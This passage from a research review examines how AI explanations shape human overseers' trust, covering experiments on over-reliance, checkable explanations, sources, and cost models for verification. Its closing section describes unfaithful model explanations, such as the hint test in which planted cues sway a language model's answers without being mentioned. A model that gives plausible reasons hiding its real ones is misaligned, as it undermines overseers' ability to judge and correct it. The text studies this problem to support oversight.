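They therefore chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most. For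 the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones. A bonus for accuracy above 90 percent discouraged blind deference on the reviews, because anyone who copied all the AI's judgements would have missed it.

On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the AI alone and 82 percent for people alone. People who also saw one-sided explanations were right 88 percent of the time. The difference between seeing and not seeing these explanations was not significant on this task or on either of the others.

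The averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, one-sided explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Without help, most people could correctly judge the reviews the AI got wrong, and participants learned after each review whether they had judged it correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and came to rely on it less.

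In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same two opposite effects among 257 medical students. The students judged 15 cases each, for 3,855 decisions in all, and in each case had to pick the right drug for a patient from five options. They first divided 100 percentage points among the options according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, with or without its reasoning, and divided the points again. They earned more for more accurate probabilities, and their accuracy also determined the size of a donation to patients. The AI was right on 73.4 percent of the question bank, and the students were right on 61.7 percent of a warm-up test from the same bank.

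| | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the right drug | 87.4% | 93.7% | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Accuracy that students' updating implied the AI had | 83.9% | 88.2% | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| Size of the change in students' probabilities (0 to 1.41) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

When the AI was right, explanations raised the probability that students gave to the right drug by 6.3 points. When it was wrong, explanations lowered that probability by 4.9 points. (An earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, has 4.3 and 4.6 points in its abstract, but its own results table already has 6.3 and 4.9.) Weighting the two effects by how often the AI was right gives the net gain:

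0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise average accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 44 percent of the time. But this net gain has the weakness that Bansal and colleagues found in earlier work. The AI was more accurate than the students, so almost anything that moved them towards its answers would have helped. Students who read explanations put an average of about 71 of their 100 points on the right drug. If they had always put all 100 on the AI's choice, they would have averaged 73.

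The harm fell mainly on students whose first choice was correct. When the AI's choice was wrong, these students ended up assigning the right drug a probability of 36 percent without an explanation and 21 percent with one. Explanations helped students who were initially wrong when the AI was right, raising the probability they assigned to the right drug from 75 to 88 percent.

The benefit of correct explanations is less certain than the harm of misleading ones. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

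### The persuasiveness weight

Khanna and colleagues explain their results with a model of how a student changes her mind. Suppose she follows Bayes' rule and knows how accurate the AI is. It recommends a given drug 73 percent of the time when that drug is right. When a different drug is right, it recommends the given one 6.75 percent of the time, because the model spreads the AI's errors evenly over the four wrong options. A bare recommendation should therefore multiply her odds on the recommended drug by 0.73 / 0.0675, or about 10.8. An explanation brings in a second factor, the persuasiveness weight ψ:

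posterior odds = prior odds × 10.8 × ψ, where ψ = exp(λq)

Here q is how good the explanation seems to her, from 0 to 1, and λ is how strongly apparent quality sways her. If λ is 0, ψ is 1 and the explanation changes nothing.

A student might give the right drug a probability of 50 percent and a wrong drug 30 percent. If the AI recommends the wrong drug without an explanation, updating by Bayes' rule raises that drug to 82 percent and lowers the right one to 13 percent. If the AI adds an explanation and she treats it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the wrong drug rises to 90 percent and the right one falls to 7 percent.

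Whether this is a mistake depends on whether explanations of right answers seem better than explanations of wrong ones. Khanna and colleagues assume that on average they don't. They reason that a language model bases its explanation on what it has concluded, without access to the truth, so the text should be equally fluent whether the answer is right or wrong. They contrast this with people, whose hesitations and hedges can suggest to listeners that they are unsure.

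The assumption that explanations of right and wrong answers are equally persuasive is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the argument. A language model may get a case wrong because the case is hard, and its explanation may then be weaker or more hedged. Explanations helped students when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, but this would happen even if explanations of right answers were twice as persuasive as explanations of wrong ones.

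The second row of the table, which is more informative, gives the accuracy that the AI would have needed for the students' changes of mind to be correct under Bayes' rule. Explanations raised this figure by 4.3 points when the AI was right and by 3.4 points when it was wrong. The two increases are similar, which suggests that most of the added trust was induced trust. One of the study's headline results is that students treated the explained AI as 15 points more accurate than its true 73 percent. They did so only in the cases that the AI got right, and in those cases they treated it as 11 points too accurate even without an explanation.

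Khanna and colleagues also conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because explanations increased the size of students' revisions more when the advice was wrong (third row). This conclusion is weaker. Students without explanations also made larger revisions after wrong advice, presumably because wrong advice more often contradicts what a student already thinks and so leaves more room to revise. In the second row, the gap between right and wrong advice was 8 points without explanations and 9 points with them. By that measure, explanations made students more willing to accept advice but no worse at telling good advice from bad.

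Half of the students saw the AI's advice as probabilities, such as 70 percent for one drug and 30 percent for another. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues infer that an explanation can make people falsely certain even when the AI states its doubt. But the two drops differ by 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.2, so the difference could easily be chance. Even with explanations, the students who saw probabilities chose the right drug somewhat more often when the advice was wrong, 11.6 percent of the time compared with 7.3 percent for the others.

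Khanna and colleagues extrapolate from these students to 500 million diagnoses a year worldwide. They value explaining every recommendation at $1.82 billion a year and explaining only to less competent doctors at $2.59 billion. These figures are unreliable, even as rough estimates. The stated inputs (a gain of 3.3 points, 500 million diagnoses and $11,000 per error) multiply to about $180 billion, 100 times the published $1.82 billion. The larger figure also seems to come from applying the 4.7-point gain among the less competent half of the students to everyone, although the other half would get no explanations. Averaged over both halves, the gain would be a little over 2 points, less than the 3.3 points from explaining to everybody.

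### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues tested both the presence and the length of explanations in one experiment. They had language models defend their answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. The shortest styles were only a statement of certainty, typically 9 words long. Short explanations added a reason and typically had 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, while long ones had 64 to 115. Of the study's 301 participants, 179 saw these styles, on 40 questions each.

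People were more confident in answers that came with a short explanation, which added a reason, than in bare statements. They were even more confident in answers with a long explanation, which added more of the same. The evidence was stronger for the first increase. Its Bayes factor was over 100, meaning that the results were more than 100 times as probable if adding a short explanation made a difference as if it made none. The Bayes factor for the second increase was 25.

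The long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC of their confidence was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of certainty, where 0.5 is chance. The Bayes factor was 0.23, which is moderate evidence that length made no difference to how well people told them apart. So the long explanations mostly added induced trust.

The experiment did not completely isolate the effect of length. The researchers got long explanations by leaving out the instruction to use as few words as possible, so the long versions contained more argument as well as more words. It is therefore unclear whether padding the short argument with filler would have increased people's confidence as much.

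Both AUC values are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 that other participants achieved with the models' ordinary explanations. One likely reason is that the researchers rotated the nine styles across questions, so "I am sure" appeared about as often with wrong answers as with right ones. People responded strongly to the stated certainty, even though it was unrelated to whether the answer was correct in this experiment.

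Stated certainty could help participants judge the model's answers if it reflected the model's own confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. This confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, far better than the participants' confidence did. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence without running a new experiment. They set two thresholds and kept only the responses in which the wording happened to fit: "not sure" when the model's confidence was below the lower threshold, "sure" when it was above the upper one, and "somewhat sure" in between. In those responses, people's confidence was better calibrated than with ordinary explanations and separated right answers from wrong ones better. But the matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They had a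 better idea of which answers to doubt, but usually didn't know enough to find the right one.

These experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all several generations old. Current models answer far more such questions correctly, and the effect of length may be larger or smaller with them.

### Explanations that leave trust unchanged or lower it

Several experiments seem to contradict the results so far, though one of them does so less than it appears to. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI that was about as good at the task as they were. Showing the AI's confidence score improved how well people's trust matched the AI's certainty from case to case. Explanations, which listed how much each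 attribute contributed to the prediction, had no perceivable effect on that match. There was some reason to expect them to help. When an AI is unsure, perhaps no single attribute contributes much to its prediction, so the list looks inconclusive and makes the reader more cautious.

This is evidence that explanations don't help people trust selectively, but they may still raise trust overall. An explanation that adds the same amount of trust to every prediction, good or bad, leaves people as selective as before.

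The experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues is a more direct challenge. They asked 327 people to find offensive tweets for a company's social media account and got valid data from 286. Participants classified 15 tweets alone, then classified them again while seeing an AI's classifications. The AI was right 97, 76 or 3 percent of the time, depending on the group. Some groups also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that had most influenced the AI or words picked at random. To check that the influential words were faithful explanations, the researchers gave the AI only those words, and its classifications stayed the same at least 97 percent of the time.

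Accuracy had the greatest influence on trust. For the AI that was right 97 percent of the time, both faithful and random highlights lowered trust. For the AI that was right 76 percent of the time, faithful highlights left trust unchanged and random ones lowered it. Faithful highlights did not increase trust in the AI that was nearly always wrong. Random highlights resemble placebos because they contain little information about the answer, but here they produced less trust than no explanation.

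*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) found that a longer explanation can earn less trust than a shorter one. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent is a program that picks its actions by consulting an explicit list of goals, facts and preferences, so it can report exactly why it did something. A full explanation includes every factor that led to the action, while a contrastive explanation includes only those that decided between the action and some alternative. For example, an agent asked why it fetched its own staff card on the way to get coffee might list six factors, including that a colleague was out of her office and that kitchen coffee is preferable to shop coffee. If the agent is asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, it needs to list only two: it had a card, and it prefers to use its own.

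Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, one read contrastive explanations and one read none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were significant. Median trust without explanations fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. However, in two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less likely than people who read none to believe that the system had done the right thing.

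So full explanations led to less trust than shorter ones, but the experiment did not establish that they led to less trust than no explanation. Winikoff cites a similar result by Kaptein and colleagues, whose participants were less likely to follow a system's recommendation when it came with an explanation. Kaptein and colleagues speculated that the explanations had told people things they already knew.

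*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied trust in an algorithm that adjusted the grades students in an online course gave each other's work. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less. A short explanation of how the algorithm worked restored their trust, but adding the raw grades and the adjustments to the explanation removed this benefit.

The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues found no clear effect of explanations on leniency, which is consistent with these exceptions. Explanations therefore often raise acceptance, but not reliably.

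### What could account for the difference

No experiment varies all the relevant conditions at once, so any account of the disagreement is partly guesswork. Some of the disagreement may be due to small samples. Papenmeier and colleagues had about 32 valid participants in each of nine groups, and Winikoff had about 35 in each of three, so moderate effects could appear or disappear by chance.

The researchers also measured different things. Winikoff used questionnaires, Bansal and colleagues recorded decisions, and Khanna and colleagues recorded probabilities with money at stake. Papenmeier and colleagues used a questionnaire and also counted how often people gave up a correct judgement to follow the AI. The two measures did not match, so an explanation may lower trust without lowering reliance.

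The content of the added text also seems to matter. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the long explanations contained a longer argument for the answer. Winikoff's full explanations added facts irrelevant to the choice people were wondering about, and the extra detail in Kizilcec's study gave disappointed students the numbers behind their grades. More argument for an answer may well raise trust while more detail about the process lowers it, in which case length matters less than what people conclude from the text.

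An explanation can also lower trust by revealing a weakness in the AI. People who used the classifier with 97 percent accuracy had labelled the same tweets themselves shortly before, so they could see that it was nearly always right. The faithful highlights then suggested that it judged a tweet by a few isolated words, which gave anyone who had imagined a more sophisticated method a reason to trust it less. If trust fell for that reason, the drop was not a mistake, at least for an overseer who expected tweets whose meaning changes with context. This would not explain why random highlights lowered trust too, but those looked like nonsense.

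Explanations of wrong advice misled the medical students even though they were working for money and for donations to patients. The amounts were small, and a student could earn at most 6 yuan (less than a dollar) per case. High stakes should make people more attentive and so harder to persuade with an empty reason, if the photocopier experiment is a guide. But these explanations contained real medical facts, arranged to support the wrong drug, and careful reading helps only a reader who knows enough to see what is wrong with the argument.

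The condition with the most evidence is how well people can judge the matter themselves. Almost anyone can tell whether a tweet is offensive or a book review is favourable, and on those tasks explanations lowered trust or helped people resist the AI's errors. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, most participants could not have answered the academic questions alone, and longer text made them more confident. Beer reviews fit the pattern less well. They were about as easy to judge as book reviews, but more of the AI's errors were on reviews that people also found hard.

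Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared how laypeople and experienced primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images with an AI's help. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the study from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, explanations written by a language model raised laypeople's accuracy the most when the AI was right, by about 13 percent, and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, by about 21 percent. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis.

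Medical students fall between these two groups, and knowledge protected them less. Khanna and colleagues sorted their students by the accuracy of their first judgements and their confidence in them. When the AI was wrong, explanations led the accurate but unconfident students to lose 12.4 points (standard error 4.9) and the accurate and confident students to lose 5.9. The less accurate students lost only 3 to 4 points, partly because they had initially given the right drug so little probability.

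## When checking an explanation exposes errors

An explanation can also give the overseer something to check. If an AI system recommends an exit from a maze and draws the route to it, anyone can trace the route and see whether it runs through a wall. Checks like this can lead an overseer to reject more wrong answers while still accepting the right ones, which improves sensitivity. But people have little reason to check an explanation unless checking takes clearly less effort than doing the task themselves, and in many experiments it did not.

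### What a check costs

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking. On this account, people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right, and they accept the AI's answer without checking it when the effort isn't worthwhile. In earlier experiments, explanations often gave people little reason to change what they did, because checking an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, to check an argument about a passage of text, a person has to read the passage.

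An invented example makes the trade-off concrete. An AI system is wrong 20 percent of the time, and each wrong answer that the overseer accepts costs her 100 minutes of repair work later. She can accept the answer unread, do the task herself, or check the explanation and do the task herself only if she finds an error. For simplicity, assume that the check exposes every error and that she makes no mistakes of her own. The expected costs in minutes are then

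accepting unread = e × L

checking = t + e × T

where e is the AI's error rate, L the cost of an accepted error, t the time the check takes and T the time the task takes.

| | Easy task (5 minutes) | Hard task (30 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unread | 20 | 20 |
| Do the task alone | 5 | 30 |
| Check a clear explanation (3 minutes) | 4 | 9 |
| Check a laborious explanation (15 minutes) | 16 | 21 |

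Without an explanation, she should do the easy task herself and accept the AI's answer to the hard one without checking it. A clear explanation gives her a reason to check the hard task, so she stops accepting errors on it. She was already avoiding the AI's errors on the easy task by doing it herself, so there the explanation saves her only a minute. The laborious explanation changes nothing, because on both tasks she has a better option than checking it.

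Checking is better than accepting the AI's output unread if t is below e × (L − T), which is 14 minutes for the hard task. If the AI's error rate fell from 20 to 2 percent, the limit would fall to 1.4 minutes, and even the clear explanation would no longer be worth checking. So as AI systems improve, overseers have less reason to check, and they will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

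Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often with the path as without it. In large mazes (50 by 50), the path reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes too.

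The format of the explanation also mattered. Participants who read the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as those who saw no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, although each saw only about three.

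As expected, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last experiment, participants chose between working with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and also getting an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

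Mazes suit this account unusually well because anyone can recognise a path that crosses a wall, and every explanation of a wrong answer contained that flaw. The experiments varied how long the check took, but a careful check would always have exposed the error. A careful reader may find nothing wrong with a language model's explanation of a wrong answer.

### Answers that can be verified

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Its standard of success is complementary performance, meaning a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The paper compares the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

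The same kind of explanation can let people verify some answers but not others. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to check the answer. If the question is whether a film review is favourable, highlighted praise for the special effects is not enough, because the review may go on to call the film terrible. The reader would have to read the whole review, just as they would without the explanation.

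Some checks can confirm an answer but not refute it. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but if the path shown goes through a wall, the maze may still have one. An overseer who finds a flaw may therefore have to solve the problem from scratch, and may wrongly reject a right answer if she doesn't. Fok and Weld also conjecture that a drawn path would help little if the question were which of three exits is nearest, because a person would need to see the shortest path to each.

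When people can verify answers, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80 percent of images correctly alone and an AI that classifies only 10 percent correctly but gives explanations that reveal whether it is right. The person accepts the AI's right answers and works alone on the rest, which gives an expected accuracy of

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Checking an explanation can work even if the explanation isn't faithful. If the AI found its answer one way and justified it another, a sound justification would still show that the answer was right.

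Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, explanations did not produce complementary performance, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. Another three showed complementary performance, but it also occurred when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The remaining five were clear successes and the only ones Fok and Weld classified as allowing verification. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they classified the studies after the results were known. For example, two of the studies used written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts, but Fok and Weld counted the rationales as verifiable only in the study that succeeded, where people could question the AI further.

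Verifiability is a matter of degree, so a check may expose only a share s of the errors. In the earlier example, such a check is worth making when t is below s × e × (L − T). For the hard task, a check that catches half of the errors is worth making if it takes less than 7 minutes. If it catches only a fifth, the limit is 2.8 minutes, so the overseer should skip even the three-minute explanation.

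### Sources, contradictions and evidence

Language models usually answer questions that can't be checked with a drawn path, but they can link to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them responses from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Each response came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

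The first two columns below show how often people gave the same answer as the AI. Sensitivity (d′) and leniency (c) are calculated from those rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

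Sensitivity starts below zero because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible than the right ones. Explanations made people more lenient, and the small rise in sensitivity that came with them was about the size of its standard error. Sources raised sensitivity by 0.48, about three standard errors, and barely changed leniency.

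The better display depends on the AI's accuracy. When the AI was right 50 percent of the time, people did best with sources alone, answering 53 percent of the questions correctly. People who also saw explanations accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. If the rates in the table stayed the same, showing both would lead to more correct answers than showing sources alone with any AI that is right more than about 57 percent of the time, but people would still accept more of its errors.

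Explanations also sometimes exposed errors by contradicting themselves. One response put more than two thirds of South America's people in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People accepted wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent of the time when it was consistent. The comparison includes only three contradictory explanations, which arose by chance and concerned different questions from the consistent ones. No right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also have led people to reject right answers.

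Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier in *Show me the evidence* by putting the evidence on the same screen as the answer. Their 208 participants reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill never produces as much energy as it took to build. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read a justification of the verdict, another read an explanation of how certain the AI was, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

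About 64 percent of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants accepted 73 percent of the right verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones. Sensitivity was about 1.0 in all three groups, and acceptance did not differ significantly between them. However, written explanations reduced how much people read. In the group without them, 83 percent opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups with them.

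Perhaps the explanations worked as summaries that saved people time without making their decisions worse. But with about 70 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest increase in over-reliance. Readers of the justifications accepted 39 percent of the wrong verdicts, compared with 36 percent in the group without written explanations. The experiment also can't show that the evidence itself improved judgement, because every group had access to it. Participants also lost nothing by choosing to do more research, which made rejecting a verdict easier than it would be at work.

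An explanation that people could check may still mislead them. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six job applicants from 0 to 100. Everyone saw each applicant's CV and an AI's score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40 percent too low for the other three. Half also saw a bar chart of how five features had affected the score. For the inaccurate scores, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's grade and English skills lowering the score, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English.

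Participants partly noticed the errors. Their ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by 27 points on average and from the accurate ones by 15. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the charts to help people notice errors, but participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who didn't. The charts made no difference for the accurate scores. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

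The charts may have failed because of the effort needed to check them. To check one, participants had to look up five items in the CV, and by then they knew most of what they needed to rate the applicant themselves. The charts did make people feel more strongly that they understood the algorithm.

### Changing how the overseer works

Some designers change the procedure instead of the explanation. One method, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in 2021: a delay before the AI's suggestion appears, a button people must press to see it, and a requirement to give their own answer first. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these measures led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones. People may have accepted suggestions less readily without getting better at telling right ones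 from wrong ones. They also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Answering first is the best known of the three. It gives overseers an answer of their own to compare with the AI's, but it did harm in the one experiment here that tested it with and without explanations. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) had 298 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. About half made a prediction before seeing the AI's, and they accepted its wrong predictions significantly more often than people who saw the AI's prediction straight away, whether or not it came with an explanation.

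Results from earlier studies were more favourable to answering first. Spillner and colleagues cite one in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, and another in which answering first improved accuracy. Their own result depends on only four wrong predictions, the same four for every participant, and participants had nothing at stake. It is still a good reason not to assume that answering first makes people more critical.

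One possible cause is that people sometimes make the same mistake as the AI. If an overseer's first answer is wrong and the AI gives the same one, she may take the agreement as confirmation. *AI, Take the Wheel* found something similar in a quiz tournament where teams answered first and then saw suggestions from two AI systems. When one system agreed with a team's wrong answer, teams passed up a correct suggestion from the other 64.5 percent of the time.

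Another approach adapts the help to how much the overseer trusts the AI at the time. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked laypeople to answer science questions and doctors to diagnose patients, 30 cases each. After each case, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors disagreed with the AI at first, they switched to its wrong diagnoses 26 percent of the time if their trust was high and 8 percent if it was lower.

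The researchers then had the AI add supporting reasons when trust was below 5 and reasons against its own answer when trust was above 8. In a test on the science questions with a small language model, this reduced the share of right answers that people rejected at low trust from 65 to 44 percent, and the share of wrong answers that they accepted at high trust from 56 to 42 percent. In a separate experiment, a forced ten-second pause at high trust also reduced over-reliance, without any added text.

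These results come from groups of only 20 or 30 people. In the experiments on supporting reasons, participants who saw the reasons also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. The method also requires an estimate of how much the overseer trusts the AI. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's interactions with the AI, their best estimate correlated with the ratings at only 0.51. Giving reasons for doubt makes sense when the AI is right about 70 percent of the time, as in most of these experiments, but it could do harm if the AI were right 99 percent of the time, because high trust would then be warranted.

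Overseers can also decide what to leave to the AI before seeing its answers. In one part of the quiz tournament, AI teammates could answer questions on their own, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Players could mute a teammate for the rest of the game. One team asked to mute its AI after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 percent confidence to a question whose answer was Christ. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have without muting. But 73 percent of the muting decisions came later than they should have, often after the AI had lost points. Players had no explanation to check before an AI answered, so they had to learn from its mistakes.

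The tournament tested delegation of whole questions, but an overseer can also delegate part of a task and keep the final judgement. In the cost example, suppose that 25 of the hard task's 30 minutes go on finding the relevant documents and 5 on judging them. The AI does only the search, which it still gets wrong 20 percent of the time, and the overseer can check the result in 2 minutes. Her expected cost is

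2 + 0.20 × 25 + 5 = 12 minutes

This is less than the 20 minutes for accepting a complete answer unread, but more than the 9 for checking a clear explanation. Splitting the task is therefore worthwhile when the complete answer is hard to check but one of the steps is easy. Splitting it also keeps her from seeing a suggested verdict that might sway her. The pilot for the fact-checking experiment slightly supports this. When Warren and colleagues asked a few testers to judge the claims themselves, the testers often read the evidence and ignored the AI's verdicts.

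### Where checking fails

A check requires someone who can recognise a right answer. Psychologists have found the same in group problem solving. According to Fok and Weld's description of this work, a member with the correct solution can convince the others only if they know enough to recognise it and the member has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Almost everybody knows enough to recognise a correct solution to a maze, but few people know enough to recognise a correct diagnosis, which may be why physicians resisted convincing explanations of wrong skin diagnoses and laypeople did not.

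People who can't judge the substance of an explanation may rely on surface features instead. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources from their evidence, some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. Expertise doesn't fully prevent this. The presence of quotations influenced the trust of the experienced players in *AI, Take the Wheel*, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was right.

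People who could check an AI's answer often don't. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When participants opened a source and the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 37 percent of the time and gave the AI's wrong answer the other 63 percent. When they left the sources closed, they answered correctly 24 percent of the time. They also spent about twice as long on the question when they opened a source, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. Participants decided when to look, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

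Sources can make an answer seem more credible even when nobody opens them. Several of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that they found answers with links more credible, and some saw missing links as a warning sign. That did little harm in an experiment where the sources were good. But many AI citations don't support the claims beside them, and unopened links of that kind would add induced trust. Warren and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29), so the people most inclined to accept an error were somewhat less likely to look for one.

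Time pressure should make all of this worse, though there is little direct evidence. Kim and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which superficial features of an explanation had more influence on people who were short of time or knowledge. The benefit of forced pauses also suggests that time pressure matters. In the earlier example, checking the clear explanation of the hard task takes 9 minutes, while accepting the answer unread does harm equivalent to losing 20 minutes of the overseer's time. If a backlog makes each of her minutes three times as valuable but the harm from errors stays the same, checking takes the equivalent of 27 minutes and she should accept the answer unread.

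The same happens when other people bear most of the loss from errors. An overseer who bears only a tenth of the loss from a wrong answer loses 2 minutes on average by accepting answers unread, so even a three-minute check takes more time than it saves her. An employer can change this by making accuracy matter to the overseer, as the 50-cent bonus did in the maze experiment, or by giving her more time for each answer.

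## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An overseer who checks an explanation usually checks whether the reasons support the answer, but she can rarely see whether they produced it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that readers often take a reasoning trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. If those readers are wrong, an overseer who approves of the reasons learns little about the model's next answer.

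In an invented example, a credit model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but its explanation cites her short employment history. The loan officer finds this reason sound and comes to trust the model. The next applicant lives on the same street and has worked for the same firm for 20 years. The model rejects him too, and this time the explanation cites his low savings. The officer can approve of every reason without learning that the model uses postcodes. She thinks her trust is intrinsic, meaning based on the model's reasoning, but it is unwarranted because it would not change even if an engineer made the model rely more on postcodes.

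### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation is faithful if it states the reasons that produced the answer, and plausible if it seems coherent and sensible to its readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats these as separate qualities because a readable and persuasive explanation may not match the model's decision process. Whether the answer is correct doesn't depend on either quality.

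Each of the three can occur without the other two. Suppose a model calls a mole cancerous whenever there is a ruler in the photograph:

| | The mole is really | Explanation given for "cancerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful only | Harmless | "There is a ruler in the photograph." |
| Plausible only | Harmless | "The border is irregular and the colour is uneven." |
| Correct only | Cancerous | "The file name contains the letter K." |

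A doctor would rightly reject the faithful explanation at once. The plausible explanation is the most dangerous of the three, because it leaves out the ruler and gives her a medical reason to accept a wrong diagnosis.

### The hint test

Researchers usually don't know a model's real reasons, so they plant one. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask the same question with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to the hinted option, they take the hint to be part of the reason. Finally, they check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. The result is a rate:

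faithfulness rate = switches in which the explanation mentions the hint / all switches

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young describes it in *Lie to Me* (2026), they planted cues such as a pattern in where the right answers to example questions appeared, or an answer attributed to an authority. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

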